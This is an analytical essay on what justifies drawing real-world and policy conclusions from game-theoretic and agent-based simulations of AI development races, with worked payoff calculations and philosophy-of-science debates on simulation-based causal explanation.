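# Warranting Causal Conclusions from Agent-Based Simulations of AI Development Races

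## Simulations of AI races and the question of warrant

Simulations of AI development races are simplified models, usually computer programs, that researchers use to study how competition affects the safety of artificial intelligence. A race model represents developers who compete to reach a technology first and who can gain speed by taking less care. Related models, called takeoff models, represent how fast AI capability grows once AI contributes to AI research. Researchers use both to draw conclusions about the world, such as that competition makes developers careless or that a certain rule would make them more careful. A warrant is whatever justifies someone in drawing a given conclusion from a given result. Someone whose thermometer has agreed with other thermometers for years has a warrant for believing today's reading, but it is much less obvious what could warrant a conclusion drawn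 from a simulated race.

In 2021, researchers who had built a race model with their colleague Francisco C. Santos used it to tell readers of The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public, which AI races governments should regulate. Some of their virtual developers tested carefully and others skipped testing. The researchers ran the simulation hundreds of times with different settings, and added sanctions for unsafe conduct and rewards for safe conduct. The results depended heavily on the length of the race. In short races, which they called "AI sprints", developers who always ignored safety always won. In "AI marathons", careless developers did not always win, and regulation held the projects back. The researchers concluded that regulators should work out how long each AI race is likely to last and worry most about those expected to end soonest.

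What would entitle them to say this? Laid out in steps, the reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. In the model, when the race is short, developers who always skip safety precautions win.
2. In real AI races that are short, companies that skip safety precautions will tend to win, and the shortness of the race is part of the reason.
3. Regulating those races would make the companies safer, at a price worth paying.
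4. Regulators should therefore attend to short races first.

Running the simulation establishes claim (1), but further runs cannot establish claim (2), because they all use the same program. Claim (3) is even harder to establish because it concerns an intervention, which means changing one factor alone to see what else changes, and nobody has done this in a real race. Claim (4) also requires a judgement about how much innovation a society should give up for how much safety.

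The newspaper-style article keeps the advice about short races from the technical paper behind it, *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), but leaves out a condition that applies even within the model. *To regulate or not* finds that regulation improves matters in short races only where the risk from unsafe development is intermediate. In this range, which the paper calls the dilemma zone, everyone would do better if everyone were careful, yet carelessness still spreads. At higher risk, developers become careful without regulation, and at lower risk, forcing them to be careful does society more harm than good.

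The model's target system, the part of the world we want to use it to learn about, consists of the companies, research centres and governments that the article discusses. Modellers distinguish verification from validation. Verification is checking that the program does what its authors intended. For example, Han and colleagues' model has a setting for how strongly developers favour the more successful strategy when they copy one another. At zero, they copy regardless of success, and a single newcomer with a different strategy should take over a population of 100 with probability 1/100. A program that returned any other figure would contain a mistake. Validation is checking that the model represents its target system well enough for its purpose. Here that would include finding out whether AI companies imitate the safety practices of more successful rivals.

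The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013, revised February 2026) describes comparing a simulation's output with observed data as the usual way to validate it, but adds that data are often sparse in the cases where people turn to simulation. AI races are an extreme example. Han and colleagues give the lack of accessible data on the race as their reason for building a theoretical model. That is a good reason to build one, but the lack of data also removes the most direct way of finding out whether the model is right.

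### What people call a simulation

The word "simulation" covers some very unlike things in this literature, and they need checking in different places.

The modelling of AI races starts with *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an algebraic model in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The enmity *e* measures how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 (indifferent) to 1 (considers it as bad as a disaster).

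Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. In the version where no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, the reasoning is short. Suppose all teams have chosen the same *s*, and one of them shaves a small amount ε off its safety. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing to a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it, so it gains ε*se*/μ. Against this, it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster, which costs it ε/*n*. Cutting corners stops paying when the two amounts are equal:

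*s* = μ / (*en*), as long as μ is smaller than *en*.

With μ = 1 and full enmity, two teams settle at *s* = 0.5, which gives a 50% chance of disaster. Five teams settle at *s* = 0.2, which raises the chance to 80%.

These numbers come from algebra rather than a simulation, so anyone can easily check them by redoing it. Nearly all the doubt is about whether real laboratories resemble the teams in the model. Armstrong and colleagues nonetheless end with practical advice, such as encouraging groups to merge so that fewer compete.

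Six years later, Han, Pereira and Lenaerts objected in their research agenda, *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War*, that the 2013 game left out how teams adapt over time and had no place for rewards and punishments. They proposed to use evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread in a population when its members copy those with higher payoffs more often. For example, if firms that skip tests earn more this year, more firms will skip tests next year, even though no firm has calculated its best plan. They promised that the work would yield "actionable policies".

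*To regulate or not* carried out the first part of that programme, with 100 virtual developers and three strategies. Some developers are always safe, some are always unsafe, and some start safe and then copy what their rival did in the previous round. This comes close to an agent-based model, a computer model that gives individual actors rules and lets the overall pattern emerge from their interaction. The standard example is Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation. Its actors are squares of two colours on a chessboard, each with a preference about its neighbours' colour, and the board ends up sharply divided even when the preferences are mild.

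In the technical paper, Han and colleagues calculate the long-run share of each strategy directly, although a reader of the 2021 article will picture hundreds of simulated races. They use a Markov chain, a process in which the chances of the next state depend only on the present one. This is possible because they assume that new strategies appear rarely, so at most two are present at once. They describe this assumption as a numerical convenience that does not affect their analytical results. The calculation avoids random variation between individual runs, but it does not help settle whether developers behave like the virtual ones. For that question, it hardly matters whether the pattern came from running the rules or solving them.

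Most takeoff models consist of equations for totals such as computing power, research effort and the share of AI research that AI can do, and contain no agents that compete, copy or decide anything. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* lets visitors enter their own values for one such set of equations, the Full Takeoff Model, and reports the results of 10,000 random samples of the values. This is a Monte Carlo method, which uses random draws to work out the properties of a model that need not itself be random. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers would not count such methods as genuine simulations, because the random draws imitate nothing in the world.

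METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes what happens in "most simulations". Each simulation runs the model's equations on one randomly drawn set of values. If 80% of simulations end in rapid growth, that percentage depends on the probabilities the modeller assigned to the possible values as well as on the equations. For this reason, Epoch AI publishes a second analysis with more aggressive guesses about the computation needed to automate all productive tasks.

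Warrant also matters for models that have no actors whose behaviour could be wrong, because people draw the same kind of conclusion from them. METR's note has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the more elaborate AI Futures Model. From it the author infers that existing trends would still bring extremely powerful AI on a medium timescale, even without the full automation of coding and the superhuman research judgement behind the faster forecasts. This is a claim about what would happen in the world if certain factors were missing, so it needs support from outside the equations, just as the claim about sprints does. The equations also change. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) puts full coding automation about three to five years later than its predecessor did, in large part because the modellers had lowered their estimate of how much AI speeds up research before that point.

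The newest race studies replace the modeller's rules with human or language-model players. In July 2026, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reported on pairs of human participants who chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. A month later, in *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) used language models as the developers in races of two to five players. They state that the game is not a full model of a real AI company, and they confine their findings to the models, prompts and settings they tested. The July study goes further and suggests that policy should aim to reduce competitive pressure. This leap from game to policy has been part of the literature since 2013 and is not confined to one group writing for a general audience.

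### What a model is for

Whether such an inference is justified depends on the model's purpose. A model can be excellent for one purpose and useless for another, so success at one is not evidence of success at the next. Four purposes matter most for models of AI races.

Prediction means anticipating something the modeller does not yet know, reliably and closely enough to be useful. A record of getting unknown cases right justifies trusting a model's predictions. Reproducing data the modeller has already seen is weak evidence, since anyone can keep adjusting a model until it fits. METR's median date of late 2032 for the near-complete automation of AI research is a prediction in this sense. It could turn out to be wrong, and everyone will be able to see if it does, but a single date is not enough to establish a track record.

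A model can also be used to explain an observed outcome by tracing a possible causal chain to it from some starting conditions. The model's mechanisms must plausibly exist in the target system, and its output must match a pattern in the world. An explanatory race model would need, for instance, a documented tendency of companies in short races to cut their testing. Even if the model's output matched that tendency well, some other mechanism might have produced it.

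Much theoretical work has the more modest aim of finding out what follows from a set of assumptions. This requires correct code or algebra and a wide search through the possible settings, but no data. Its findings are limited to those assumptions. This best describes what Han and colleagues did in 2019. They varied the length of the race, the risk of a setback, the speed gained by carelessness and the chance of getting caught. Then they checked what changed with more than two competitors, or with disasters that hurt everyone in the race. The work is careful, but they did not compare the output with a race that took place.

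Illustration requires the least, because one clear case is enough to show that something can happen. Schelling's chessboard model is a good illustration because it shows that sharp segregation can arise without strong prejudice, but it does not show what caused segregation in any actual city.

Measured against these, the 2021 article has a problem. Its writers told the public that they had varied the settings "to predict how real-world AI races might pan out", but they had only explored assumptions. They could reply that they forecast a general tendency, not dates or quantities. They could also cite the philosopher Wendy Parker's point, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that detailed quantitative predictions may call for stricter standards than claims about how a whole class of systems behaves in general. The reply is fair, but a claim about a general tendency of real races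 still needs evidence from real races.

The model does support a narrower but useful conclusion. It provides a worked-out case in which developers compete, some cut corners, and regulation makes things worse. Even if the assumptions of that case are false of every actual race, it refutes the claim that regulating an AI race must always leave society better off. The recommendation to "regulate the sprints first" requires further evidence about how risky the real races are and how much speed their entrants gain by carelessness. Han and colleagues say something close to this in the technical paper, where they tell policy makers to consider carefully whether a race is in the dilemma zone before they act.

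## A two-developer race worked through

Han and colleagues published the final version of their race model in 2020. Two developers race for supremacy in a field of AI, which takes *W* rounds of safe work to reach. In each round, both choose between safe and unsafe work. Safe work costs *c* and proceeds at speed 1. Unsafe work avoids that cost and proceeds at speed *s* > 1, so a developer who always works unsafely finishes in *W*/*s* rounds. (From here on, *s* means speed, not a team's level of safety as in the 2013 model.) If the race takes 90 rounds at the safe pace and *s* is 1.5, that developer finishes after 60.

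In each round, the two developers share a benefit *b*, which represents sales of intermediate AI products, in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish also wins a much larger prize, *B*. If they finish together, they split the prize.

Being unsafe carries two risks. In each round, an unsafe developer has a probability *f* of getting caught and earning nothing from that round. A developer that was unsafe in every round also has a probability *p* of suffering a setback that destroys all its earnings. This second probability is proportional to the share of rounds in which the developer was unsafe, so it is *p*/2 for a developer that was unsafe in half of them.

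For a single round, leaving the prize and the setback aside, the developer in the row earns:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | *b*/2 − *c* | (1 − *f*) × *b*/(*s* + 1) + *f* × *b* − *c* |
| Unsafe | (1 − *f*) × *sb*/(*s* + 1) | (1 − *f*²) × *b*/2 |

The top right entry is the longest because it covers two possible outcomes for a safe developer with an unsafe rival. The safe developer takes the whole benefit if the rival gets caught, and only the slower developer's share otherwise.

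With *b* = 4, *c* = 1, *s* = 1.5 and no chance of getting caught, the four entries become 1.0 (both safe), 0.6 (safe against unsafe), 2.4 (unsafe against safe) and 2.0 (both unsafe). Unsafe work has the higher payoff whatever the rival does, and both developers get more when both are unsafe than when both are safe. As *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* points out, this makes the single round a game of Deadlock rather than a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both end up worse off than if both had cooperated. So without monitoring, the payoffs within a round give these developers no reason to be careful, and their only reason is the setback.

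### How a strategy spreads

To predict behavior from payoffs, Han and colleagues average each strategy's earnings over the rounds it plays. Two safe developers each get half the prize after *W* rounds, which adds *B*/(2*W*) to each one's payoff per round. An unsafe developer facing a safe one gets the whole prize after only *W*/*s* rounds, which adds *sB*/*W*, but it keeps its earnings with probability 1 − *p*.

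For one of their short races they set *W* = 100, *B* = 10,000 and *f* = 0.5, with *b*, *c* and *s* as above. Per round, this gives:

- 51 to each developer if both are always safe,
- 1.8 to a safe developer whose rival is always unsafe,
- 151.2 × (1 − *p*) to that unsafe rival,
- 76.5 × (1 − *p*) to each if both are always unsafe.

Developers then copy one another. One that earns *x* compares itself with another that earns *y*, and adopts the other's strategy with probability

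1 / (1 + e^(−β(*y* − *x*))).

This is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. The number β sets how strongly a difference in earnings affects the probability of copying. With β = 0.1, a developer copies one that earns the same with probability 0.5, one that earns 10 more with probability 0.73, and one that earns 50 more with probability 0.99. It also mistakenly copies one that earns 10 less with probability 0.27.

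The long-run share of each strategy then takes a few steps to calculate. Suppose that all but one of *Z* = 100 developers are always unsafe, and the odd one out is always safe. For each possible number *k* of safe developers, from 1 to 99, we work out what the two strategies earn on average against the rest of the population, and call the safe strategy's lead *d*(*k*). The copying rule makes the next change a loss of one safe developer rather than a gain of one in the ratio e^(−β*d*(*k*)) to 1. Chaining these ratios together gives the probability that the lone safe developer's strategy eventually takes over:

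ρ = 1 / (1 + e^(−β*d*(1)) + e^(−β(*d*(1) + *d*(2))) + … + e^(−β(*d*(1) + … + *d*(99)))).

If β is zero, every term equals 1, which gives the 1/100 in the earlier verification example. Han and colleagues repeat this calculation for every ordered pair of their three strategies (always safe, always unsafe, and the conditional one that copies its rival). The six takeover probabilities determine how often a population moves from one uniform state to another, and therefore the fraction of time it spends in each, which they report as "frequency".

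In a large population with two strategies, the strategy that earns more against an opponent equally likely to use either one takes over more easily. Game theorists call this strategy risk-dominant.

### Short races and long ones

In a short race the prize swamps everything else, and the round payoffs drop out of the comparison. Two safe developers then do better than two unsafe ones when *B*/(2*W*) is larger than (1 − *p*) × *sB*/(2*W*), which simplifies to

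*p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

Safety is risk-dominant, and therefore tends to spread, when *B*/(2*W*) is larger than (1 − *p*) × (*sB*/*W* + *sB*/(2*W*)), which simplifies to

*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

With *s* = 1.5, the two thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Including the round payoffs, with the numbers listed above, lowers the upper threshold only to 0.77. The dilemma zone lies between the thresholds. At *p* = 0.6, for example, two careful developers earn 51 each and two careless ones earn 30.6 each. But a careless developer earns 60.5 against a careful rival, so carelessness spreads and everyone ends up with 30.6.

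"Better" here means higher social welfare, which Han and colleagues define as the average payoff in the population. The population consists only of developers, so customers and bystanders have no payoffs in the model. When the paper recommends leaving a low-risk race alone because regulation would lower welfare, "welfare" means only the developers' average payoff.

The thresholds for short races depend on the speed *s* but not on the chance of getting caught, because a developer who gets caught loses one round's income, at most 4 in this example, while the prize is worth 150 a round to a careless winner. Han and colleagues also tried a harsher penalty, under which an exposed developer loses its income in all later rounds too, and the results for short races stayed the same. They conclude that short races call for controlling the speed of development. The model does not include a regulator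 who could take away the prize itself, which would change the situation. With more than two developers, the dilemma zone grows and the zone in which safety spreads by itself disappears, because a larger group is more likely to include at least one careless developer, who then wins.

For long races the advice reverses. When *W* is a million, the prize adds at most 0.015 per round, so the outcome depends on the round payoffs. Without monitoring, two unsafe developers earn 2(1 − *p*) each and two safe ones earn 1, so both do better unsafe when *p* is below 0.5. However, the conditional strategy does at least as well as the always-unsafe one once *p* reaches 0.25. Between 0.25 and 0.5 the population therefore drifts towards safe development, although its members would earn more by being unsafe. Han and colleagues also call this a dilemma zone and recommend promoting speedy, unsafe innovation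 there. Monitoring can produce the same situation. If unsafe developers get caught half the time, the always-safe strategy beats the always-unsafe one at every level of risk, even though two unsafe developers would still earn more than two safe ones when *p* is below a third. This is why the paper suggests that less monitoring can raise welfare in a long race.

The threshold of 0.25 depends on who bears the risk of a setback. Against an always-unsafe rival, the conditional developer is itself unsafe from the second round on. Since risk grows with the share of unsafe rounds, it should face almost the full probability of a setback. But in the paper's table of average payoffs it faces none, and earns about 2 a round while its rival earns 2(1 − *p*). That makes sense if a setback can only strike whoever finishes first, since the conditional developer never does. If we assign it the same risk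 as its rival, the threshold moves from 0.25 to 0.5 and, without monitoring, the gap closes. Han and colleagues similarly report that when participants share the risk of disaster, the dilemma zone of long races shrinks and disappears, while the results for short races don't change. The advice to encourage risk-taking in long races thus depends heavily on who bears the setback.

The long-race threshold is also a small example of verification. *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), an earlier draft of the same work, compares two safe developers with two unsafe ones but uses the payoff of an unsafe developer facing a *safe* rival, which is 2.4, where its own payoff table requires 2.0. The error doesn't matter in short races because the prize is so much larger. In long races without monitoring, it moves the threshold from 0.5 to 0.58. Anyone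 with the payoff table can find the error in a few minutes, which is an advantage of models this small.

### The 2026 version in numbers

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* uses a simpler race, and Pham and colleagues adopted its rules for their language models. The values of *b*, *c* and *s* are the same, so the round payoffs are again 1.0, 0.6, 2.4 and 2.0. There is no monitoring and no finishing line. The race lasts at least five rounds and ends with probability 0.2 after the fifth and each later round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The developer who has made more progress when the race ends wins a prize of 100, which is split if they tie.

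Only a developer that wins or ties for first can suffer a setback. If it was unsafe in every round, it loses everything with probability *p*, including its round payoffs. A developer that finishes behind keeps its round payoffs, however unsafe it was.

This example uses two strategies, always safe and always unsafe. A fixed length of nine rounds can replace the random length because earnings rise linearly with the number of rounds and the length never changes who wins.

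- If both are safe, they tie. Each earns 9 × 1.0 + 50 = 59, with no risk.
- If one is unsafe, it gains half a step every round and always wins. It earns 9 × 2.4 + 100 = 121.6 and keeps this with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected payoff is 121.6(1 − *p*). The safe developer earns 9 × 0.6 = 5.4.
- If both are unsafe, they tie again. Each earns 9 × 2.0 + 50 = 68 and keeps it with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected payoff is 68(1 − *p*).

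Three thresholds divide the range of *p*. Two safe developers each do better than two unsafe ones when 59 > 68(1 − *p*) (*p* > 0.132). Safety is the best reply to a safe rival when 59 > 121.6(1 − *p*) (*p* > 0.515), and to an unsafe rival when 5.4 > 68(1 − *p*) (*p* > 0.921).

The type of game changes at each of these points. Throughout the table below, two safe developers earn 59 each, and a safe developer facing an unsafe one earns 5.4.

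| Risk *p* | Unsafe against safe | Both unsafe | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 109.4 | 61.2 | Deadlock: both choose unsafe and are better off for it |
| 0.30 | 85.1 | 47.6 | Prisoner's Dilemma: both choose unsafe and are worse off for it |
| 0.60 | 48.6 | 27.2 | Coordination: each does best by matching the other |
| 0.90 | 12.2 | 6.8 | Coordination: each does best by matching the other |
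| 0.95 | 6.1 | 3.4 | Safety pays more whatever the rival does |

The experiment used risks of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. With only these two strategies, none of these risks produces a Prisoner's Dilemma, the game people usually have in mind when they say that competition traps developers into carelessness.

In the coordination range, from 0.515 to 0.921, "everyone safe" and "everyone unsafe" are both equilibria, so we need risk dominance as well as best replies to tell which one to expect. Against a rival who is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, a safe developer expects (59 + 5.4)/2 = 32.2 and an unsafe one expects (121.6 + 68)(1 − *p*)/2 = 94.8(1 − *p*). These are equal at *p* = 0.660, and safe is the less risky choice only above that value.

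In the 0.6 row, a developer should therefore be safe only if it is at least 68% confident that its rival will be safe too, whereas in the 0.9 row 3% confidence is enough.

Under the copying rule, the change at 0.66 is abrupt. For these payoffs, with 100 developers and β = 0.1, the takeover formula gives a population that is almost never safe at *p* = 0.65 and safe 99.6% of the time at *p* = 0.67. The exact tipping point for 100 developers is 0.664. The change is more gradual when copying is weaker, and with β = 0.01 the population is safe 0.2% of the time at *p* = 0.6 and 97% of the time at *p* = 0.7.

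The short races in the 2020 model have the same cost, benefit and speed as this game, but their dilemma zone runs from 0.33 to 0.78, while here it runs from 0.13 to 0.66. The zones differ because the two models treat time differently. In the 2020 model, careless developers reach the prize sooner, so two careless developers earn more prize money per round than two careful ones. In the 2026 game, carelessness doesn't shorten the race, so two careless developers split the same 100 that two careful ones would. For a regulator who knew that *p* was 0.25, the 2020 model would support leaving the race alone and the 2026 game would support stepping in. At 0.7, the advice would be reversed. Neither treatment of time is obviously right for AI companies.

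The two-strategy calculation also omits conditional strategies, which *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* adds. One of them starts with an unsafe move and then copies the rival's previous move. Against an always-safe rival, it is unsafe only in the first round, gains half a step, and stays ahead for the rest of the race. In a nine-round race it collects 2.4 + 8 + 100 = 110.4, and even at *p* = 0.9 its risk is only 0.9 × 1/9, or 10%. Its expected payoff is therefore about 99, compared with 59 for being safe throughout, so "always safe" is not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels once this strategy is available.

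At *p* = 0.9 the only equilibrium is the conditional strategy that starts safe. Two developers who follow it are safe in every round, so we would observe the same conduct as before, but now each is safe because the other would retaliate. A developer who retaliates stays half a step behind an unsafe rival, where setbacks cannot affect it. At *p* = 0.6 starting unsafe remains the equilibrium, as expected from risk dominance. In the fuller model the population switches from mostly unsafe to mostly safe at around 0.6, close to 0.66.

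### What the calculation supports

The two-strategy calculation supports a causal claim about a population of equally fast developers who meet in pairs under these rules, keep to one strategy for a whole race, and copy those who earn more. In that population, raising the winner's risk of losing everything from below about 0.66 to above it, with all else held fixed, causes safe development to replace unsafe development as the usual behavior.

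This result shows the effect of risk. It can't show whether competition causes unsafe development, because every race in the calculation includes a rival. To test that, we need to compare these races with the case of a lone developer. Pham and colleagues give a formula for the round payoffs with two or more developers. If we extend it to one, a lone developer earns 3 a round when safe and 4 when unsafe, and it can't lose the prize to a rival. Over nine rounds, its expected payoff is 127 if it is always safe and 136(1 − *p*) if it is always unsafe, so being unsafe has the higher expected payoff only when *p* is below 0.07. When *p* is between 0.07 and 0.66, a developer that would be safe alone becomes unsafe when a rival enters. In this model, competition therefore causes unsafe development over a wide range of risks, but not all of them.

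Both sentences depend on assumptions that somebody could reasonably deny of AI companies:

- Developers copy success. Between 0.515 and 0.921 both conventions are stable, and it is the copying rule that selects one of them. Developers who calculated their best replies could get stuck at either, and the switch at 0.66 would have no special importance. Whether the rule suits AI laboratories is a separate matter.

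- The rivals are equal. Suppose instead that one of them starts so far ahead that the other cannot catch up. The laggard never wins, so it never faces a setback. Being unsafe earns it 21.6 instead of 9 against a safe leader, and 18 instead of 5.4 against an unsafe one. It will be careless at every value of *p*, and raising the risk does nothing to change its conduct.

- The prize is known and fixed. The switch at 0.66 is surprisingly insensitive to its size, moving only from 0.645 to 0.666 as the prize grows from 10 to 1,000. The point at which mutual carelessness starts to hurt the developers is much less stable, and falls from 0.39 to 0.02 over the same range. Uncertainty about the prize is harder to accommodate. Han and colleagues begin the published paper by observing that the mere belief in a race can make it real, but the developers in their model have no beliefs about the prize at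 all. They respond only to what they and others have earned.

- The risk is private. A setback costs the careless winner its earnings and costs nobody else anything. This hardly matters for predicting what selfish developers do, but it matters a great deal for judging the result. At *p* = 0.1, two careless developers together earn 4.4 more than two careful ones, and on average they suffer 0.2 setbacks per race. If each setback did more than 22 units of harm to outsiders, about a fifth of the value of the prize, this gain would be a loss to society as a whole, and the developers would go on exactly as before.

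## Causal claims inside a model and about the world

The sentence "competition raises unsafe development" can express at least four claims, and each needs more support than the one before it:

- The model claim: in this program or set of equations, adding a rival makes developers less safe.
- The possibility claim: in some real system, competition could make developers less safe.
- The actual-cause claim: competition is making AI developers less safe.
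- The policy claim: a particular measure, such as merging the two leading laboratories, would reduce unsafe development by a stated amount.

The nine-round race supports the model claim for risks of a setback between 0.07 and 0.66. The possibility claim also requires that the model's assumptions can all be true together in some real situation. The actual-cause claim requires that they describe AI companies closely enough and that no other influence cancels the effect. The policy claim also includes a quantity, and it concerns a situation that doesn't exist yet. A company that expects a strict licensing rule next year may hurry its releases to get ahead of it, so a relationship that held before the rule may not hold afterward.

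Even a causal claim about the model itself can be hard to establish. It is easy to trace why a result changes in a game with two strategies, but larger agent-based models contain many non-linear interactions that make their results difficult to explain. Modellers usually vary the inputs and observe the output. In *Using causal discovery to analyze emergence in agent-based models*, Janssen, Sharpanskykh and colleagues supplement this with causal discovery algorithms, which infer from data which variables affect which others. The data come from the model itself, so the method helps modellers understand their own programs.

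### Perfect interventions on the wrong object

The philosopher James Woodward defines causation in terms of interventions. In the version given in *Some problems of causal inference in agent-based macroeconomics* (Henschen, 2025), *Y* causally depends on *X*, relative to a chosen set of variables, if and only if some possible intervention on *X* changes *Y* while all the other variables in the set stay the same. "Possible" here means hypothetical, so nobody has to carry it out.

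Statisticians more often use potential outcomes. Each unit, say a developer, has one outcome if it receives a treatment, *Y*(1), and another if it doesn't, *Y*(0), and the effect of the treatment is the difference between them. We can observe only one of the two, which statisticians call the fundamental problem of causal inference. Manzo and Sage (2024) explain in *Perspectives on Causality* that the usual way around this problem is to randomly assign many units to treatment or no treatment and compare the average outcomes of the two groups.

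The fundamental problem of causal inference disappears for a simulated developer because we can observe both potential outcomes for the same developer, which no experimenter in the world can do. In the nine-round race at a risk of 0.3, a developer without a rival expects 127 from safe work and 95.2 from unsafe work, so it chooses safe work. If we give the same developer a rival and keep the prize and the risk the same, it chooses unsafe work. If the race involved chance, we could run it with and without the rival using the same random numbers.

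However, we intervened on a table of payoffs. In the game, "add a rival and hold everything else fixed" has an exact meaning because the modellers chose everything else. Its meaning is much less clear in the real AI industry, where a new company hires its rivals' staff, pushes down prices, and attracts investors and perhaps regulators.

Even a government willing to run a randomised experiment on AI companies would have trouble analysing the results. The standard analysis assumes no interference, meaning that one unit's treatment does not affect another unit's outcome. Manzo and Sage quote Michael Sobel as saying that "interference is the norm" where behaviour is embedded in social interaction. In an AI race, interference between developers is what researchers want to study. An experimenter could randomise entire races instead of individual developers, but that would require many separate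 AI races.

### What growing a pattern explains

Woodward's definition and potential outcomes are both dependence accounts of causation, which say that the effect would have been different without the cause. Production accounts require that the cause produce the effect through a chain of smaller events. Manzo and Sage argue that agent-based models suit production accounts, because such a model contains the agents, their interactions and every step from the individual rules to the overall pattern.

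Joshua Epstein, one of the best-known advocates of agent-based modelling, turned this idea into a motto: "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain its emergence." Growing a pattern means writing rules for individual agents and running them to produce the pattern. Rules that produce it are called generatively sufficient for it.

The motto is partly right. When the nine-round race has two equilibria, best replies alone don't explain how an industry would reach one of them, and the copying rule supplies that explanation.

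But the motto gives only a necessary condition. *ABM fundamentalism* (2016) quotes Epstein's own statement that generative sufficiency is "a necessary, but not sufficient condition for explanation". So a modeller whose simulation produces careless developers can't cite the motto as proof of having explained carelessness. Growing a result probably isn't even necessary to explain it. Armstrong and colleagues explain algebraically why teams take more risk when there are more of them, without growing that result. León Medina (2017), in *Analytical Sociology and Agent-Based Modeling*, worries about the opposite case, in which a researcher generates the pattern without understanding the process that produced it, so the program becomes another black box.

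### Three ways to get careless developers

Suppose we observe an industry in which every developer is unsafe in every round. The payoffs of the nine-round race can generate this pattern in at least three ways:

- Copying. The risk is 0.6, and developers imitate whoever earns more. Mutual safety would be stable for developers who calculated their best replies, but imitation leads the population to carelessness.
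- Dominant payoffs. The risk is 0.3, and developers calculate correctly. Unsafe work pays more whatever the rival does.
- Overconfidence. The risk is 0.93, at which safe work pays more whatever the rival does. But the developers believe that the risk is 0.05, and act on that belief.

Social scientists call this equifinality, and it matters because the three industries respond differently to the same change. The table shows what the developers do after each of three interventions when their only options are to be always safe or always unsafe.

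| Source of carelessness | Each developer races alone | Risk rises by 0.07 | Developers learn the true risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Dominant payoffs | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Overconfidence | Unsafe | Unsafe | Safe |

A regulator who wanted to make winners bear more of the risk would succeed in the copying industry and fail in the other two. Publishing better risk estimates would work only on the overconfident developers. (The copiers look at earnings and have no beliefs to correct.)

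The overconfident developers also pose a problem for the claim that competition raises unsafe development. With a believed risk of 0.05, a developer with no rival expects 129.2 from unsafe work and 127 from safe work, so it chooses unsafe work anyway. Competition therefore plays no causal part in that industry, although the industry looks the same from the outside as the other two. A race model that reproduced this behavior perfectly would still be wrong about its cause.

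### What a possible explanation is worth

According to Manzo (2022) in *Agent-based Models and Causal Inference*, the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff argued from problems of this kind that an agent-based model can't give a full causal explanation, because nobody can get evidence for every element of its mechanism. He also argued that it can't support a merely possible explanation, because nothing in the method picks one out from all the other possible causal histories. His example was the artificial Anasazi model, a simulation of a prehistoric farming population in Arizona that draws on unusually rich archaeological data.

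Corinna Elsenbroich replied to the first part of the argument that demanding complete knowledge of what individuals do would rule out causal explanation anywhere in the social sciences. Historians explain wars without knowing what every minister thought. An explanation needs evidence only for the parts that produce the effect, which in the copying industry would mean evidence that developers imitate successful rivals.

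The second part has drawn several replies. Lorenzo Casini holds that even very simple models can give potential explanations that help identify actual causes, provided that the models are credible with respect to the target. He requires sound theoretical principles and psychological assumptions, and results that survive changes in parameter values and modelling assumptions. Casini and Dardashti (2016), in *How Theoretical Explorations Explain*, restate the idea by saying that a minimal model explains when exploring it shows which factor makes the result robust. Petri Ylikoski and Emrah Aydinonat hold that the value of simple models lies in families of related models, which help researchers formulate rival explanations and see how a given explanation relates to them. Priori (2025), in *Simulare per spiegare*, defends agent-based models in economics as "how-possibly" explanations, which reconstruct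 a plausible mechanism by which something could have happened.

These replies succeed for the possibility claim, and Ylikoski and Aydinonat's seems the most useful for AI races. A researcher who has compared the three careless industries knows to check whether companies without close rivals are more careful and whether they know the risks they run. Grüne-Yanoff is right that the models alone aren't enough to choose among the three, but listing the candidates is still a contribution.

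This contribution is modest, though, and some modellers have been content with that. Macy and Sato, defending one of their models against the charge that it lacked realism, said that it could generate hypotheses for testing but could not "bear the burden of proof". Petter Törnberg is more pessimistic, arguing that social life is too contingent for us to know how a simulated mechanism would behave in the real world. Taken strictly, his argument would also undermine inferences from one real company to another, which people often make with some success. It is fairer to treat contingency as a reason to want evidence from the particular setting.

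### When simulations count as causal evidence

The most careful case for a larger role comes from Casini and Manzo (2016), in *Agent-based Models and Causality*. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Agent-based models can produce causally relevant evidence when, and only when, they meet specific conditions.
2. Methods that start from data, such as experiments and statistical analysis, face analogous challenges.
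3. On a pragmatist view of evidence, what matters is what a piece of evidence contributes to an inquiry, whatever method produced it.
4. The two kinds of method contribute complementary and equally important evidence, so combining them makes a causal conclusion more credible.

Everything in (1) depends on the conditions. Manzo and Sage describe three ways a model can gain the realism it needs. Theoretical realism means that the rules for individual behaviour rest on theories with empirical support. Input realism means that the modellers estimate parameters and interaction patterns from data outside the model. Output realism means that they compare the results with a specific dataset, not just a general tendency.

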